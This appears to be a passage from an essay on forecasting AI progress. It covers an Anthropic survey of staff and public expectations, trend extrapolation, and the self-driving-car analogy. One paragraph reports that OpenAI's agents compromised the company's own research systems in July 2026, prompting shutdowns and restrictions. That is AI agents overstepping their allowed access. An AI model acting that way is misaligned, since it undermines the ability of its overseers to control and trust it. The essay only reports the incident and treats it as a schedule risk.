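The largest comparison of AI insiders with the public is Anthropic's survey of August 2026, the source of the 91 percent in the earlier table. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists 1,334 staff and 10,980 American adults as respondents. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do at the time, but staff expected that in 2030 AI would be able to do 75 percent of their own working hours on average, while employed adults expected 28 percent.

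Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Much of the disagreement between the groups seems to come from experience with AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said it cut some tasks to a quarter of the time or less. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 17.1 percent from the staff's answers and 5.4 percent from the public's.

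That experience is a kind of private information, and much of it may reach other workplaces later. But Anthropic employs many programmers, and AI has changed programming more than any other work. Staff who project their own time savings onto nurses and electricians would be generalizing from an unusual group.

### Which earlier technology AI resembles

AI companies' forecasts a year or so ahead most closely resemble Moore's extrapolation of a trend line. The Digest's forecasters did best where they had a series of scores to extend. In his 2025 interview, Amodei traced his confidence to 2019, when he and his colleagues measured how models improved with more computing power and data. Those models cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and they forecast that the trend would hold at $100 million and beyond. It has held so far over at least a ten-thousandfold increase in training cost, a far longer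 extrapolation than the one that misled Livermore.

The longer-term forecasts are about things that nobody has measured. For example, there is no series of past scores for an automated researcher. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench come with clean feedback, unlike real AI research.

In one Anthropic test, AI agents worked on an AI safety problem that the company had set, with a fixed scoring rule. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In another test, Anthropic showed a model the work leading up to each of 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path. A second model judged the suggested next step better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models'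 suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Someone who forecast the automated researcher from the 97 and 64 percent results would be extrapolating from limited tests, as Livermore's designers did from smaller lasers.

Rare failures have also begun to affect schedules. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down the service it used for training, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August new worries about hacking ability led to further limits, and computing power for its newest class of models fell 59 percent in a week. Increased use by other models made up for about 85 percent of that drop, and OpenAI announced its intern a month later. These disruptions delayed OpenAI by weeks, whereas Cruise lost its permits over one accident. A company whose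 agents misbehave can, at least for now, move the work to older models.

AI companies have as strong a motive to predict early arrival as the Shuttle's backers and the fusion firms had. Anthropic began its investor roadshow on 10 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Announcements*) and is now a $1 trillion public company (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Redwood Research argues that Amodei gains from implying that progress is fast and that his predictions came true. But 421 people with nothing to sell expected only half the revenue that came in, and a need for money can't explain their error.

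### The analogy with self-driving cars

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the most detailed argument about AI based on an earlier technology. Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, was an insider predicting that transformative AGI would arrive late, though he said the essay used none of the company's private information.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates a 0.4 percent chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less by 2043. The paper multiplies the probabilities of ten necessary steps, from new algorithms to avoiding a war over Taiwan, with each probability assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

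Their main cautionary example was self-driving cars. They collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when cars would drive themselves, and graded 27 as too optimistic and four as still open. They argued that driving should be far easier than AGI, since rats and goldfish have learned a version of it. It took so long because streets keep producing unusual situations and because cars have to practice on real roads, whereas a chess program can play millions of games in hours. They thought much other valuable work had both problems.

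The list is less damning than it looks. Eight of its 31 entries are Musk's, and it excludes people who predicted dates that were too late, as Rodney Brooks did. The essay also cited investors' retreat from robotaxis as evidence, but Waymo has since built a working service in several cities.

Their explanation of the delay in self-driving cars has held up better than their analogy between cars and AI. If slow practice held cars back, AI should improve fastest in fields like programming, where a computer can check answers immediately. Models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from the low single digits to near the top in two years. The programming part of AI research may avoid the problem that cars had, but choosing which experiments to run doesn't, because feedback takes weeks.

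They considered cost the least likely condition to be met, giving a 16 percent chance that AI would match a person for under $25 an hour. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in August 2026, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day for about 25 hours of agent time, or about $38 an hour. An hour of an agent's work is not yet worth an hour of a researcher's, and the spending and time figures may not cover quite the same usage. But the price is already close to the threshold, 17 years before the forecast's deadline.

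None of this makes their forecast wrong, since its deadline is 2043. Even if the first three steps (algorithms, fast learning and cost) were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would multiply to about 10 percent. Those seven include cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip factories, and no delays from regulation, war or pandemics. Progress in software is little evidence about most of those, so the analogy with cars has weakened more for AI that works on a computer than for AI that has to move around.

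OpenAI's automated researcher belongs to the first kind. The company set its date 29 months ahead. The robotaxi firms that delivered took two to four times as long as they had said, and if OpenAI takes twice as long, the automated researcher will arrive in August 2030. In October 2025 the Redwood Research author's median date for fully automating research engineering at the leading company was around the start of 2032, which would be a slip factor of about 2.6 if the two goals were the same. The intern's slip factor of 0.9 suggests less delay, but the intern by definition works under human direction. The closest measure to miles per disengagement that OpenAI has published is how often people have to step in, and the company chose how to count it.
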